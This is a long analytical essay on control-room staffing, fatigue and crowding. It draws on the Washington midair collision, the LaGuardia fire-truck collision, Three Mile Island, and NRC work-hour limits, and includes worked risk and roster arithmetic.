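He had been at the supervisor's post for 2 hours 25 minutes. Before that, he had worked three other spells of duty since 4.30 p.m., with a total of six minutes between them, according to the position log. Under the contract between the FAA and the controllers' union, nobody should have to work more than two consecutive hours without a break away from the operation, and towers enforce this strictly. But the contract does not cover supervisors, so he had no guaranteed break, although he had to make sure that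 everyone else rested.

The NTSB thought the supervisor was probably less alert because of his long time at the post and his complacency. It based its view of the effect of time partly on Thackray and Touchstone's experiment with students, which is weak evidence about an experienced supervisor who moves around a room and talks to people. He told investigators that he felt good, and they found it unlikely that he was short of sleep. The differences between his memory and the recordings are strong evidence that he was not following the traffic, but they do not show how much of that was due to fatigue and how much to treating the combined posts as normal.

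The third backup was the conflict alert, which warns controllers by sound and on the radar display when aircraft may be getting too close. Wilson (2026) reported to the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the alert often went off at this airport, that it looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was, and that controllers might have become desensitised to it. The supervisor did not remember hearing the alert, which is consistent with desensitisation.

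It fits the local controller less well. He called the helicopter less than two seconds after the alert can be heard on the recording. His mistake was to ask the helicopter crew a question when FAA rules called for a safety alert to both crews, with the position of the other aircraft and an instruction to act immediately. The investigators attribute this to his workload, since asking a question takes less thought than working out positions and a safe turn. They concluded that a standard alert would have let either crew take immediate action. The tower never warned the jet's crew. The controller had meant to tell them about the helicopter, but other tasks kept him from doing so.

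The backups shared a weakness. The helicopter crew had said that they could see the jet, and visual separation had worked so often that the controller had little reason to doubt them. But flight 5342 was one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark, and he wrongly assumed that the crew had identified the right one. Their answer would probably have reassured anyone else in the cab who heard it. This is the dependence described earlier, and it would also have affected a separate helicopter controller. The NTSB found only that with separate posts the helicopter "might have received" a better and earlier warning.

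### The case for one controller

Some of the tower's controllers told investigators that they preferred the combined arrangement because one person knew where all the traffic was and did not have to spend time coordinating with a colleague. The argument has some merit, because a helicopter that crosses the path of a landing jet concerns both positions. If the positions are split, two controllers have to coordinate, whereas one controller handling both can slow the helicopter to suit the jet without a conversation.

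The controllers also saw advantages in splitting the positions, which gave them another set of eyes, a less crowded frequency and one person who could concentrate on helicopters. The tower's procedures also dealt with the boundary problem by making the helicopter controller responsible for separating helicopters from arriving and departing airplanes. A separate helicopter controller's main job that night would have been this conflict, with five aircraft to think about and no takeoffs to fit between landings.

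Combining the positions also did not give pilots the full benefit of having one controller, because the tower kept a separate radio frequency for helicopters so that it could split the positions easily. Pilots on both frequencies heard the controller, but airplane and helicopter crews could not hear each other. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether everyone should share one frequency when the positions are combined, which would help pilots picture the traffic but crowd the channel.

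With three or four aircraft, the controllers who favoured combining the positions were probably right, since coordination takes effort and there is little to watch. Each extra aircraft adds to what one person must remember, so the better arrangement can change within ten minutes. The board criticised the tower for keeping the positions combined continuously while traffic rose and fell.

### The tower's share of the causes

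The NTSB put other causes ahead of the combined tower positions. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review such routes and the data about them, and its failure to act on earlier recommendations. Next is the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The board also listed as causes the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's loss of awareness under the workload of the combined positions, and the Army's failure to make sure that pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. The helicopter was flying above the route's maximum altitude.

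Some of the tower's workload came from approach control. The approach controllers had agreed to leave four miles between arrivals, but an FAA review after the accident found that they left less about 40% of the time. To make room for takeoffs, tower controllers routinely asked arriving crews to switch to runway 33, as the local controller did that night. In 2023 the approach facility had asked for a lower arrival rate, but its manager told investigators that the request went no further because it was "too political".

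Visual separation also reduced controllers' workload. Applying standard distances to every helicopter would have required them to keep stopping helicopters and sending airliners around for another approach. An extra controller would have made this system safer, but a route that kept helicopters well below arriving airplanes would have removed much of the danger regardless of tower staffing.

Better equipment on the aircraft would also have given more warning than the tower's alert did. AVweb's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’* reports simulations in which ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast, could have warned the airline crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. The local controller reacted to the conflict about 20 seconds before impact.

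### LaGuardia, 22 March 2026

Almost fourteen months later, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), two controllers were in the tower. One worked local control, and the other worked ground control and was also the controller-in-charge, who does the supervisor's job when no supervisor is present. They had 18 and 19 years' experience, and neither had been at the post for an hour, so a long spell of watching cannot explain the collision.

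An airplane near one of the terminals declared an emergency at 11.31 p.m. While the ground controller coordinated the response, the local controller took over the radio on both frequencies. The local controller cleared the fire truck to cross the runway less than two minutes after clearing the jet to land on it. The jet was then 130 feet up and about 4,400 feet from the crossing.

About eight seconds after the clearance, and just after an instruction to another airplane, the local controller told the truck to stop. A firefighter in the truck heard the word "stop" but did not know whom it was for, and the truck kept accelerating. The controller repeated the call with the truck's name about eight seconds later, and the collision followed about four seconds after that. If two people had been working the positions separately, the ground controller would normally have needed the local controller's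 agreement before sending a vehicle across an active runway, which would have provided a check before the truck moved.

The tower's surface radar system did not issue an alert. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, and the system showed them as two blurred targets that it could not match against the jet's track. The red lights at the runway entrance worked, but the truck set off while they were still lit.

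LaGuardia had a stricter rule than Washington about combining tower positions. Reuters' *LaGuardia controller staffing may have violated procedures on night of collision* (2026) quotes a 2023 procedure that forbids consolidating the tower into one position until midnight or 90 minutes into the shift, whichever is later. The rule dates from a 1997 runway collision at the same airport. The Flight Safety Foundation (1999) reports that one controller had worked every position since 12.11 a.m. before that collision, which the midnight limit alone would have allowed.

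It is not clear that the tower broke the rule in 2026. Two people were on duty, and they may not have formally combined their positions. One took over the other's radio during an emergency. But this had the effect the rule was meant to prevent, and the evening was busy. Reuters counted 70 airline takeoffs and landings between 10 p.m. and the crash, compared with an average of 53 for the same period. In an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), Homendy cautioned against blaming the controllers and described the tower as "a heavy workload environment".

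The most important news since the preliminary report is an unnamed government official's claim that two other controllers left about an hour before their shifts ended (Funk, 2026, *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early*). They were due to be at the airport when the crash happened and could have helped when the tower got busy. The FAA is pursuing discipline that could include firing them. The claim does not contradict the preliminary report, which describes two controllers as normal for the overnight schedule. The overnight shift begins at midnight, and the two who left were on the evening shift.

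The two-hour rule may have led to their early departure. In *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (Rose, 2026), former LaGuardia controller Tom Lintner explains that when a break falls at the end of a shift, managers sometimes let controllers go home early instead, which is called an "early shove". A controller driving home cannot help with a six-minute emergency. The NTSB has not published findings about the departures. AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia* described the investigation as still open in October 2026, and Funk expects the final report in 2027.

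In Washington, spare controllers were in the building but nobody called them, while those at LaGuardia had already left, if the official is right. A spare controller helps only if someone keeps them within reach and decides to use them while there is still time for a handover. At LaGuardia, the controller-in-charge was responsible for that decision while also working ground control and dealing with the emergency. A rule about midnight could not replace that decision once both controllers were fully occupied.

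### Making the decision sooner

After the Washington collision, the NTSB asked the FAA to limit how long supervisors may stay at their post, and to let each facility adapt the limit to its staffing. It also asked for a tool to help supervisors assess risk as conditions change, a more prominent conflict alert for more serious conflicts, and a log entry with a reason whenever a tower combines any post with local control. The log entry is the simplest of these to adopt, and would restore a practice the Washington tower dropped in 2024. Supervisors could still combine posts, but would have to do so deliberately.

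The risk tool could do more if it included numerical thresholds. If the Washington tower had required separate posts whenever one controller had ten aircraft, the rule would have applied 13 minutes before the collision, in time for someone to come back from break and take a briefing. But that threshold comes from hindsight, and nobody has shown how often one controller there handled ten aircraft without trouble. If that happened every evening, the rule would keep calling people back from the breaks that keep them alert, and supervisors would soon look for ways around it. The FAA could test thresholds against its traffic recordings before choosing one.

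The FAA's replies became public on 18 May 2026. According to The Air Current, the agency said it had fully addressed seven of the recommendations and planned to address more than half by the end of 2027, but the replies were vague about how it would carry out some of them. In September the NTSB judged 11 of the 33 replies unacceptable, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. The main dispute is over ADS-B In, which the FAA has not agreed to require. The FAA has made more progress on the helicopter routes, finishing reviews in four cities, beginning them in six others and issuing a directive on keeping helicopters and airplanes apart. AVweb's summary of the September verdict mentions neither supervisors' hours nor the risk tool.

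AVweb's *FAA Tightens Line Up And Wait Requirements* reports that since November 2026, a tower may place an airplane on the runway ahead of its takeoff clearance only if a supervisor or controller-in-charge is on duty and working no other post. The FAA previously recommended this staffing but did not require it. A tower without enough people has to give up the procedure and may handle fewer departures. At LaGuardia, where the controller-in-charge was also the ground controller, the rule would have barred the procedure but let the tower keep operating with two people. In Washington, the local controller used the procedure in the last two minutes before the collision, but the tower would have met the requirement because the supervisor was working no other post.

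## Crowding in the control room and people in the danger area

Some of the Washington controllers preferred to have one person work both posts because two people have to spend time coordinating. Every extra person in a control room adds some coordination work, along with noise, interruptions and blocked views. Where the process can explode or leak, an accident may also kill the extra person.

### How talk grows with the crew

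A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 people make 3 pairs, 5 make 10 and 8 make 28. Each person who joins a room of n people adds n pairs. If each pair needed to exchange 30 seconds of information every ten minutes, the exchanges in that time would total 1.5 minutes for 3 people, 5 minutes for 5 people and 14 minutes for 8 people.

| People | Pairs | Total talk per ten minutes | Share of each person's time |
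|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 minutes | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 minutes | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 minutes | 20% |
| 8 | 28 | 14 minutes | 35% |
| 12 | 66 | 33 minutes | 55% |

If every pair in a crew of eight talks for 5% of the time, the 28 pairs need 14 minutes of talk in every ten minutes. Conversations then have to overlap, and each is noise to everyone outside it. Real crews don't talk this evenly, and 28 is the upper limit on the number of pairs. If everyone reports to one supervisor, only seven pairs need to talk, and each of the other crew members spends only 5% of the time talking. But the supervisor, who is supposed to be watching the whole room, still spends 35% of the time talking.

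Onlookers add interruptions even if they never talk to each other. The operator who waits for the tank's alarm in the earlier example has seven minutes of work to do before the valve starts to close, and one minute to spare. If ten onlookers each ask one 20-second question every 20 minutes, the operator will get three or four questions in those seven minutes. Answering them takes about 70 seconds, so the tank overflows. The operator also needs time to find the right place in the procedure again after each question.

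### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a page about the first day by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, names the four men who handled its early stages. They were a shift supervisor in charge of both reactors on the site, a shift foreman and two control room operators. Even on an ordinary day, they worked amid loudspeaker pages and alarms that went off many times an hour.

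The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979) explains how control rooms usually become crowded. Soon after an event begins, the rest of the shift reports to the control room for assignment. Managers call in other people, and some come unasked. At Three Mile Island, equipment operators, radiation protection staff and technicians all reported to the control room, although most of their work was elsewhere in the plant. Staff also carried out the emergency plan there, which added to the confusion.

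The task force reports that crowding hampered the operator's access to the controls and instruments on several occasions, and that the room had to be "forcefully cleared" several times so that the operators could work. Its account gives no head count.

The President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident described some of the calls and visitors the control room received that morning. By 7.50 a.m., officials at the NRC's regional office had a direct telephone line to the control room. Soon after 8 a.m., the news director of a Harrisburg radio station called the plant and asked for a public relations official. Someone connected him to the control room instead, where a man said he couldn't talk because they had a problem. Five NRC inspectors arrived at 10.05 a.m. After a briefing in the control room of the undamaged reactor, their leader sent two of them to the control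 room of the damaged one and two to measure radiation, and stayed behind to relay their reports.

By late morning, operators and supervisors were crowding the control room. Radiation levels there had risen above the NRC's limits, so people put on filtered face masks, which made it hard for those managing the accident to understand each other. At 11 a.m., all nonessential staff had to leave the island. The next afternoon, while the reactor was still in trouble, the state's lieutenant governor toured the control room.

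Senior managers in the control room can also create doubt about who is in charge. Under US rules, only someone with a senior operator's licence may direct licensed operators, so the shift supervisor is in charge until another licensed supervisor or manager formally takes over. A senior manager without that licence has no legal authority to give such orders and has not demonstrated knowledge of the plant's systems. But an operator who hears one instruction from the shift supervisor and another from the supervisor's boss may hesitate over which to follow. According to the task force, people at Three Mile Island questioned who was directing the work.

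The task force doesn't say how long any of this delayed the crew, or trace a particular mistake to the crowd. The crew's most damaging error, overlooking the stuck relief valve, probably began before most of the visitors arrived. The next shift's supervisor, who was one of the early arrivals, corrected it.

The larger group that gathered later did not always notice more. At 1.50 p.m., hydrogen exploded inside the containment building, the thick-walled structure around the reactor. People in the control room heard a thud, and a chart recorded a sharp rise in pressure. Michael Ross of the operating company examined the chart within a minute or two. He and others thought an instrument fault might have caused the reading, and someone attributed the noise to a ventilation damper slamming shut. Nobody recognised the explosion until late the next day. They all had the same two clues, and apparently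 no one expected hydrogen, so their judgements were far from independent.

### Talking helps people who understand the system

Idaszak and Hulin compared active pairs of students, who had to prevent deviations, with passive pairs, who only had to wait for alarms. They also tested the effects of talking. The students, all men, each watched half of a simulated system, and the two halves affected each other. The researchers told some pairs to talk continuously while monitoring, about anything they liked. The others had to keep silent but could look at their partner's screen for information. A documentary film played throughout to tempt students whose minds wandered.

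Students who talked were slower to notice alarms. How much they talked about the task depended on their instructions. Active pairs made an average of 116.5 remarks while monitoring, about 106 of them on the task. Passive pairs averaged 96.2, about 50 of them on the task. Among the active students, talking seemed to delay detection of early warning signs by about a second and speed up the corrections that followed, though both effects fell just short of statistical significance.

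Then a component failed, and each pair had to find out which one. Talking during the diagnosis made it take longer for everybody. Active students who talked took the longest and gave the most plausible answers, while passive students who talked gave the least plausible ones. That difference was also marginal (p = 0.08), but earlier talking had a clearer effect. Passive students who had talked during the monitoring took longer over the diagnosis than those who had kept quiet.

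Students who talked while diagnosing the fault also felt less stress and less personal responsibility. This resembles social loafing, but the researchers linked it to worse diagnoses only among the passive students. Active students may have used their partners for information, while passive students may have let their partners do the thinking.

Idaszak and Hulin also cite research on airline crews by Foushee and colleagues. Crews who exchanged more information about the flight and acknowledged each other's remarks made fewer errors, and crew members who did not know each other spent more time on small talk. These findings are observational, so good crews may simply talk more about the flight. Even so, cutting all conversation would be a poor remedy for crowding.

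The experiment suggests that in a control room, a second operator who understands the process is worth the extra talk, but a bystander who can only read alarms aloud may slow the crew down. Every team consisted of two students, who were told to chat and monitored for 30 minutes at most, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a third or fifteenth person in the room.

### Keeping the controls clear

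The Three Mile Island accident led to new rules on how many operators must be on duty and to measures to keep other people out of their way. Guidance from before the accident already said that the operator at the controls should have an unobstructed view of the panels and be able to reach them. Plants commonly mark the area around the controls on the floor, and anyone not operating the reactor needs permission to enter it. This keeps the operator's view and reach clear, but people outside the area can still interrupt with questions.

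The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's task force therefore wanted to limit entry to the control room. Only the people directly operating the plant, technical advisers whom the crew asked for or the plan required, and NRC staff named in advance would be admitted. A written procedure would give the person in charge the authority to turn others away, including, by implication, that person's own bosses. Command could pass only to someone with a current senior operator's licence. A manager would have to take command formally before giving orders, and would otherwise remain an adviser.

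The task force proposed two other places on each site for people turned away from the control room. Equipment operators, technicians and other support staff would wait for assignments at an operational support centre, in contact with the control room. Engineers and managers would work from a technical support centre close to the control room, with the same radiation protection and its own display of the plant's condition.

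The engineers at Three Mile Island could not give good advice because they lacked reliable, detailed data on the plant's condition, and drawings of critical parts were missing or wrong. Without the display, engineers in another room would have to telephone the operators for data, so the operators would still be interrupted, by calls rather than by people at the panels. Government officials also struggled for two days to reach the plant's senior managers, and the new centre would give them a place to call.

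Advisers next door may also be less likely to adopt the crew's explanation, but they rely on the same instruments, and the thud and the pressure spike could have misled them just as easily. The access list has to leave room for people who haven't been working on the problem. A rule that kept out the supervisor who suspected the valve would have done more harm than good.

Another remedy is to ban unnecessary talk at critical moments. Since 1981, the FAA's "sterile cockpit" rule has barred airline crews from nonessential conversation and tasks during taxi, takeoff and landing, and at other times below 10,000 feet except in cruise. A control room can apply a similar rule while an operator changes reactor power or starts a hazardous transfer. That rule should ban only irrelevant talk, so that the most junior person present still feels free to shout that a valve is open.

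In Idaszak and Hulin's experiment, students who were silent while monitoring and then had to start talking to each other found fault diagnosis the most stressful, while those who talked throughout found it the least stressful. Talking occasionally about what the process is doing may prepare a crew for a fault better than hours of silence.

Nearly all of this rests on accident reports and common sense. Crowds gather at serious accidents, which are hard to manage anyway, so comparing crowded and uncrowded emergencies would exaggerate the harm crowds do. To isolate the effect of crowding, researchers could give similar crews the same simulated fault with no visitors, five or fifteen, have the visitors ask realistic questions, and time each step of the response. None of the evidence involves AI. An AI assistant that interrupts with alerts and explanations would take up operators' attention, as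 a visitor's questions do, but how much this would burden them needs testing.

### The fewest people for the shortest time

When radiation reached the Three Mile Island control room, the onlookers were exposed to it as well as being in the way. People who handle explosives have a rule for limiting exposure to danger, which the US armed forces call the cardinal principle. It is to expose the fewest people to the smallest amount of explosives for the shortest time that still allows them to do the work safely and efficiently.

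Each part of the rule reduces harm differently. If fewer people are present, fewer die if something explodes. Working with less explosive shrinks the area in which people could die, but slowly. The danger distance grows roughly with the cube root of the quantity, so cutting the quantity to an eighth only halves the distance, approximately. A shorter job reduces the chance that people are there during an explosion.

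In practice, each workplace has a posted limit on the amount of explosives and on the number of people. Visitors and supervisors count towards the limit on people, as workers do. The rule is aimed largely at people with no task, such as a manager who has come to look. It does not require anyone to work alone, so if a job needs a second person to hold a part, check a step or drag an injured colleague out, the minimum is two people.

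Rocket launches follow the same logic. Ground crews leave the pad before hazardous steps such as loading propellant, and controllers run the countdown from a distance, which is more than three miles at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida. It is harder to protect people who have to be at the rocket. Space Shuttle astronauts boarded after most of the propellant was loaded, helped by a small ground crew. SpaceX instead boards its astronauts first and loads the propellant after the ground crew has left, with the capsule's escape system armed. This keeps the ground crew away from the fuelled rocket, but the astronauts are on board during fuelling, which some of NASA's advisers opposed.

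Adding people to a job in a danger area exposes more of them but may shorten the job. At about noon on the first day of the Three Mile Island accident, three employees entered the auxiliary building, where radiation was very high in places, and each received a dose of 800 millirems, for a total of 2,400. A fourth person would have raised the total to 3,200 if the visit had lasted as long. The total would have fallen only if the fourth person had shortened the visit by more than a quarter, so that each person received less than 600.

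### How much safer an extra person must make the job

The same arithmetic applies when the danger is a sudden accident. Suppose n people work in the danger area, an accident would kill all of them, and its probability is q. The expected number of deaths is n × q. Adding a watcher changes the probability to q′ and puts n + 1 people at risk, so expected deaths fall only if

(n + 1) × q′ < n × q

Writing r for the proportion by which the watcher lowers the probability, so that q′ = (1 − r) × q, this becomes

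r > 1 ÷ (n + 1)

If six people are already exposed, adding a seventh lowers expected deaths only if that person makes the accident more than one-seventh, or about 14%, less likely. Suppose the accident has a probability of one in 1,000, so that expected deaths are 0.0060. If the seventh person cuts the probability by 10%, expected deaths rise to 7 × 0.0009, or 0.0063. Each of the original six is safer, but the risk to the seventh outweighs their combined benefit. If the cut is 20%, expected deaths fall to 0.0056.

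When one person is working alone in the danger area, adding a second doubles the number of people exposed, so the second person must halve the probability of an accident just to keep the expected number of casualties the same. This is why a technician doing a dangerous task alone often has a colleague watching by camera from behind a wall instead of standing alongside.

An operator can prevent only accidents caused by faults an operator could catch. Suppose that missed faults cause a quarter of the accidents and that each operator misses one fault in ten. Under the handbook's formulas, a second operator cuts missed faults by 45% at high dependence and by 77% at moderate dependence, which lowers the probability of an accident by about 11% and 19% respectively. If six people are already exposed, adding the second operator as a seventh raises the expected number of deaths in the first case and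 lowers it in the second, so whether the second operator saves lives can depend on how independently the two operators work.

The threshold falls when an accident would also kill people outside the site. If it would kill m members of the public on average, they count in the total before and after the watcher arrives, and the condition becomes

r > 1 ÷ (n + m + 1)

| Workers already exposed | No public deaths | 10 public deaths | 100 public deaths |
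|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 25% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 14% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

On a remote test site with three workers, an extra watcher must prevent more than a quarter of the accidents to offset the added risk to themselves, but at a chemical plant beside a town, preventing one in a hundred may be enough. The two-man rule for nuclear weapons is compatible with the fewest-people rule for the same reason, because an unauthorised or accidental detonation could kill so many outsiders that the risk to one extra guard hardly affects the total.

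The formula so far assumes that the extra person is in as much danger as everyone else. If the extra person would die in only a fraction v of the accidents, the condition is

r > v ÷ (n + m + v)

With six workers exposed and no public at risk, a watcher behind a blast wall who would die in one accident in ten needs to cut the probability of an accident by only 1.6% to offset the added risk. For a watcher out of range, v is zero, so any reduction lowers the expected number of deaths. Exposure was no reason not to call a second controller to the Washington tower, because everyone at risk was in the air.

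These thresholds count only lives. They leave out injuries, damage, wages and the chance that the newcomer causes an accident, for instance by distracting the others. They also add up the risks of different people, although the seventh worker might reasonably question taking on a risk for the benefit of the other six.

### Watching from a distance

A remote control room is meant to let people monitor a site without exposing them to its hazards. Aker BP plans to run the Yggdrasil field, more than 150 kilometres off Norway, from shore. According to POWER, two of its platforms will normally be unmanned, and the company hopes to leave the third, the main platform, unmanned for periods. A second or third operator in Stavanger does not increase the number of people at risk offshore, though the control room there can still become crowded.

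Equipment failures bring some people back into the danger area. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy writes that one misstep in shutting down or restarting an offshore field can lose a week's production or require an emergency helicopter trip by technicians. A fair comparison with a staffed platform therefore has to include those flights and the hours that maintenance crews spend on board. If moving the operators ashore led to more emergency visits, those visits would offset some of the reduction in danger.

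The operators on shore also depend on a communication link, and the event they need to respond to can cut it. A fire on the platform can burn through the cables, and a storm can damage the platform and the link together. Suppose the link is down for 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If the outages were unrelated to events offshore, only about one fault in 1,000 would happen while the operators could not see or act. If instead one serious fault in ten also cuts the link, the people on shore can do nothing about a tenth of serious faults, however many of them are watching.

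A second link by a different route helps if the same event is unlikely to cut both. The platform also needs its own protection system that can bring it to a safe state without instructions from shore. Havtil examined this function, among others, in its audit.

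## How many people one extra post needs, and what happens to fatigue

A company needs several people to keep one post filled day and night, because operators need time off to sleep. This also applies to operators who watch an offshore platform from land, although they are safe from a fire on it. If the company adds a post without hiring those people, its existing operators work longer hours, and tired operators miss more faults.

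### Five people for one post

A week has 168 hours. Suppose each operator has a 40-hour week and spends 85% of it at the post, with the rest going on leave, illness and training. Each then covers 34 hours, so the post needs

168 ÷ (40 × 0.85) = 4.9 people

The US nuclear regulator uses about the same number. NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) includes a criterion that a plant should have at least enough licensed staff for five shift rotations. The criterion was written for large conventional reactors, and reviewers consider whether a new design needs it. Five crews who share the week equally each spend 33.6 hours at the post, which leaves 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week, or 16%, for training and absence. If one of the five people resigns, the other four each have to cover 42 hours, or about 49 once the company allows for absences.

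If an operator's salary is $120,000, a round figure for illustration, and benefits and payroll taxes add 40%, each operator costs $168,000 a year. The post needs 4.94 operators, so it costs about $830,000 a year.

Covering the extra post with overtime can look cheaper than hiring. The post takes 8,736 hours a year, which cost about $756,000 at one and a half times the hourly rate, with no extra benefits or leave to pay for. Overtime can also start on the next shift, while a new reactor operator needs more than a year of training.

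### A third post for ten people

If ten people cover two posts around the clock, they work 336 hours a week in total, or 33.6 hours each. A third post raises the total to 504 hours, or 50.4 each. But at 85% availability, an average of only 8.5 people are at work each week, and they work about 59 hours each.

| People sharing three posts | Average weekly hours at 85% availability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59.3 |
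| 11 | 53.9 |
| 12 | 49.4 |
| 13 | 45.6 |
| 15 | 39.5 |

The first hire reduces average hours by more than five, and the fifth reduces them by much less. A company that cannot afford five hires can therefore still relieve most of the strain with two or three.

### How long US reactor operators may work

The NRC first tried to limit working hours with guidelines. Lochbaum (2017), in *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue*, describes a 1982 letter in which the NRC told plants to limit shifts to 16 hours and allow at least eight hours between them, and points out that guidelines are not enforceable. Since 2009, plants have had to follow the limits in Part 26 of the NRC's regulations. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* explains how several of them work.

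| Limit | Normal operation | First 60 days of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in any 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Hours in any 48 | 26 | 26 |
| Hours in any 7 days | 72 | 72 |
| Break between shifts | 10 hours, or 8 if a crew is changing shift schedules | Same |
| Long break | 34 hours in any 9 days | Same |
| Days off for operators | Weekly average of 1 on 8-hour shifts, 2 on 10-hour shifts and 2.5 on 12-hour shifts | 3 in each 15 days |
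| Days off for maintenance staff | Weekly average of 1 on 8-hour shifts, 2 on 10-hour or 12-hour shifts | 1 in any 7 days |

Plants average the normal days off over a shift cycle of up to six weeks. Since 2011 they have been able to limit each person to an average of no more than 54 hours a week instead of counting days off. This average covers a period of up to six weeks that moves forward seven days at a time. The other limits still apply.

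An operator on 12-hour shifts with 2.5 days off a week works 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours, which equals the limit on average weekly hours. An industry group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had asked to average the hours over a calendar quarter, and later objected to moving the averaging period forward one week at a time. The NRC explained in the Federal Register that fixed periods would let a plant put long weeks at the end of one period and the start of the next. For example, an operator could work three weeks of 36 hours and three of 72, then three more of 72 and three of 36. Each six-week block averages 54 hours, but the operator has worked six 72-hour weeks in a row. If the period moves forward a week at a time, the second average is 60 hours, which exceeds the limit.

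Larry Lawson, a reactor operator, objected that the alternative, a 54-hour weekly average, would ease the restrictions and increase fatigue. The NRC replied that the alternative managed fatigue about as well as the days-off rule. Lawson was partly right about the restrictions, because at nominal shift lengths the days-off rule holds operators to 48 hours a week on 8-hour shifts and 50 on 10-hour shifts. The alternative makes no difference on 12-hour shifts, and it is stricter for maintenance staff, who could average 60 hours under the days-off rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists, often a critic of the NRC, supported the alternative partly because it treated all workers alike.

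Ten people covering three posts average 50.4 hours a week, which is legal but close to the 54-hour limit. An operator who works 59 hours a week for all six weeks exceeds it. One who takes one of those weeks off averages about 49 hours and complies, provided the week off counts as zero hours. With 11 people, even operators who are never absent stay just under 54. The law therefore permits a roster of 11 where five rotating shifts would need 15, so compliance alone does not show that a plant has enough people.

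Managers can waive a limit, but waivers are not suited to covering a permanent shortage. A senior manager must determine that the waiver is needed to prevent or mitigate a condition that threatens safety or security, and plants should use waivers only for circumstances they could not reasonably have controlled. A supervisor must also assess the worker within the four hours before they exceed the limit. If another qualified worker becomes available during the shift, the NRC expects the plant to send home the worker on the waiver.

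The counted hours exclude the handover between shifts, which the NRC says usually needs no more than 30 minutes. A person who works six 12-hour shifts can therefore spend 75 hours at the plant and record 72. Time spent putting on protective clothing does count, and one questioner complained that this made a schedule of six 12-hour shifts almost impossible.

### What tiredness does to detection

The NRC argues that people need full days off because they otherwise spend some of the time between shifts shopping, looking after children and seeing to repairs, and so lose sleep. The lost sleep adds up over weeks. NRC guidance also lists stressful conditions and sleep disorders as causes of fatigue, so an operator on a 40-hour week can still arrive tired.

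There is little public evidence on how many more errors operators make after months of long work weeks. In its recent decisions on work hours, the NRC describes a greater potential for error but gives no rate. The available numbers come from simulators and laboratories, mostly with conventional automation, and each covers a different part of the problem.

Among the experiments described earlier, Thackray and Touchstone's experiment covers time on watch, and the military planning exercise covers sleep inertia at 3 a.m. Griffiths and colleagues measured fatigue itself and found that students were 1.40 times less likely to catch a missed conflict for each extra point of fatigue on a ten-point scale.

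The fatigue result can be used to estimate whether a tired pair misses fewer faults than one rested operator. If a rested operator misses 10% of faults, and each extra point of fatigue divides the odds of catching a fault by 1.40, an operator who is two points more tired misses about 18%. The table uses Swain and Guttmann's dependence formulas to calculate miss rates for pairs.

| Condition | One operator misses | Both miss, moderate dependence | Both miss, high dependence |
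|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 10% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Two points more tired | 18% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

At moderate dependence, a tired pair still misses about half as many faults as one rested operator. At high dependence, the pair misses slightly more than the rested operator, so the second post costs money without improving detection. High dependence is also more likely at the end of a long week, because both people are tired for the same reason at the same time. The two-point increase in operators' ratings is a guess, since nobody has measured how much a 59-hour week raises them. The result is a reason for caution about staffing a second post through overtime, but it does not show that overtime always cancels the benefit.

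### Relief for three people and two screens

An extra person can also reduce fatigue if that person takes over some of the watching. Suppose two screens each need one person watching throughout a 12-hour shift. With two people, each watches for 12 hours. If a third watches alongside them, all three watch for 12 hours. If the third instead relieves the others in turn, each person watches for eight hours and has four away from the screens.

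The rotation below changes one person every half hour and repeats after three hours.

| Time from start | Screen 1 | Screen 2 | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 to 0:30 | A | B | C |
| 0:30 to 1:00 | A | C | B |
| 1:00 to 1:30 | B | C | A |
| 1:30 to 2:00 | B | A | C |
| 2:00 to 2:30 | C | A | B |
| 2:30 to 3:00 | C | B | A |

Once the cycle is running, everyone watches for an hour and then has half an hour off. At each change, the person who stays has been watching for the past half hour and can correct a poor briefing. If both people changed at once, neither newcomer would know what had just happened.

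Each change takes some attention. At two minutes each, the 23 changes in a 12-hour shift take 46 minutes. Hourly changes would halve this but lengthen each watch to two hours. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, every missed conflict came after 90 minutes of watching, which favours the shorter watch. However, the students in the experiment had no breaks, so it did not test whether half an hour away fully restores attention.

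The person on break is also a standby operator, who is a short walk from the screens and last saw them at most half an hour ago. This works only if all three people are qualified on both screens and the supervisor does not give the person on break another job. Someone who spends every break answering the telephone is not resting, and someone sent out on a round may not be back in time for the change.

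Using the third post for relief shortens each watch, but without new hires it lengthens the working week. The same ten people now average 50.4 hours a week at work. They spend two-thirds of that time, or 33.6 hours, at the screens, as they did before the company added the post. The other 16.8 hours are spent in a break room instead of at home. That may still be worthwhile on a night shift when a lapse could be dangerous, but anyone short of sleep would be better off with the hours at home. Rotation also doesn't prevent fatigue caused by the time of day, since all three operators are still awake at 4 a.m.

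### Outage hours at Palisades

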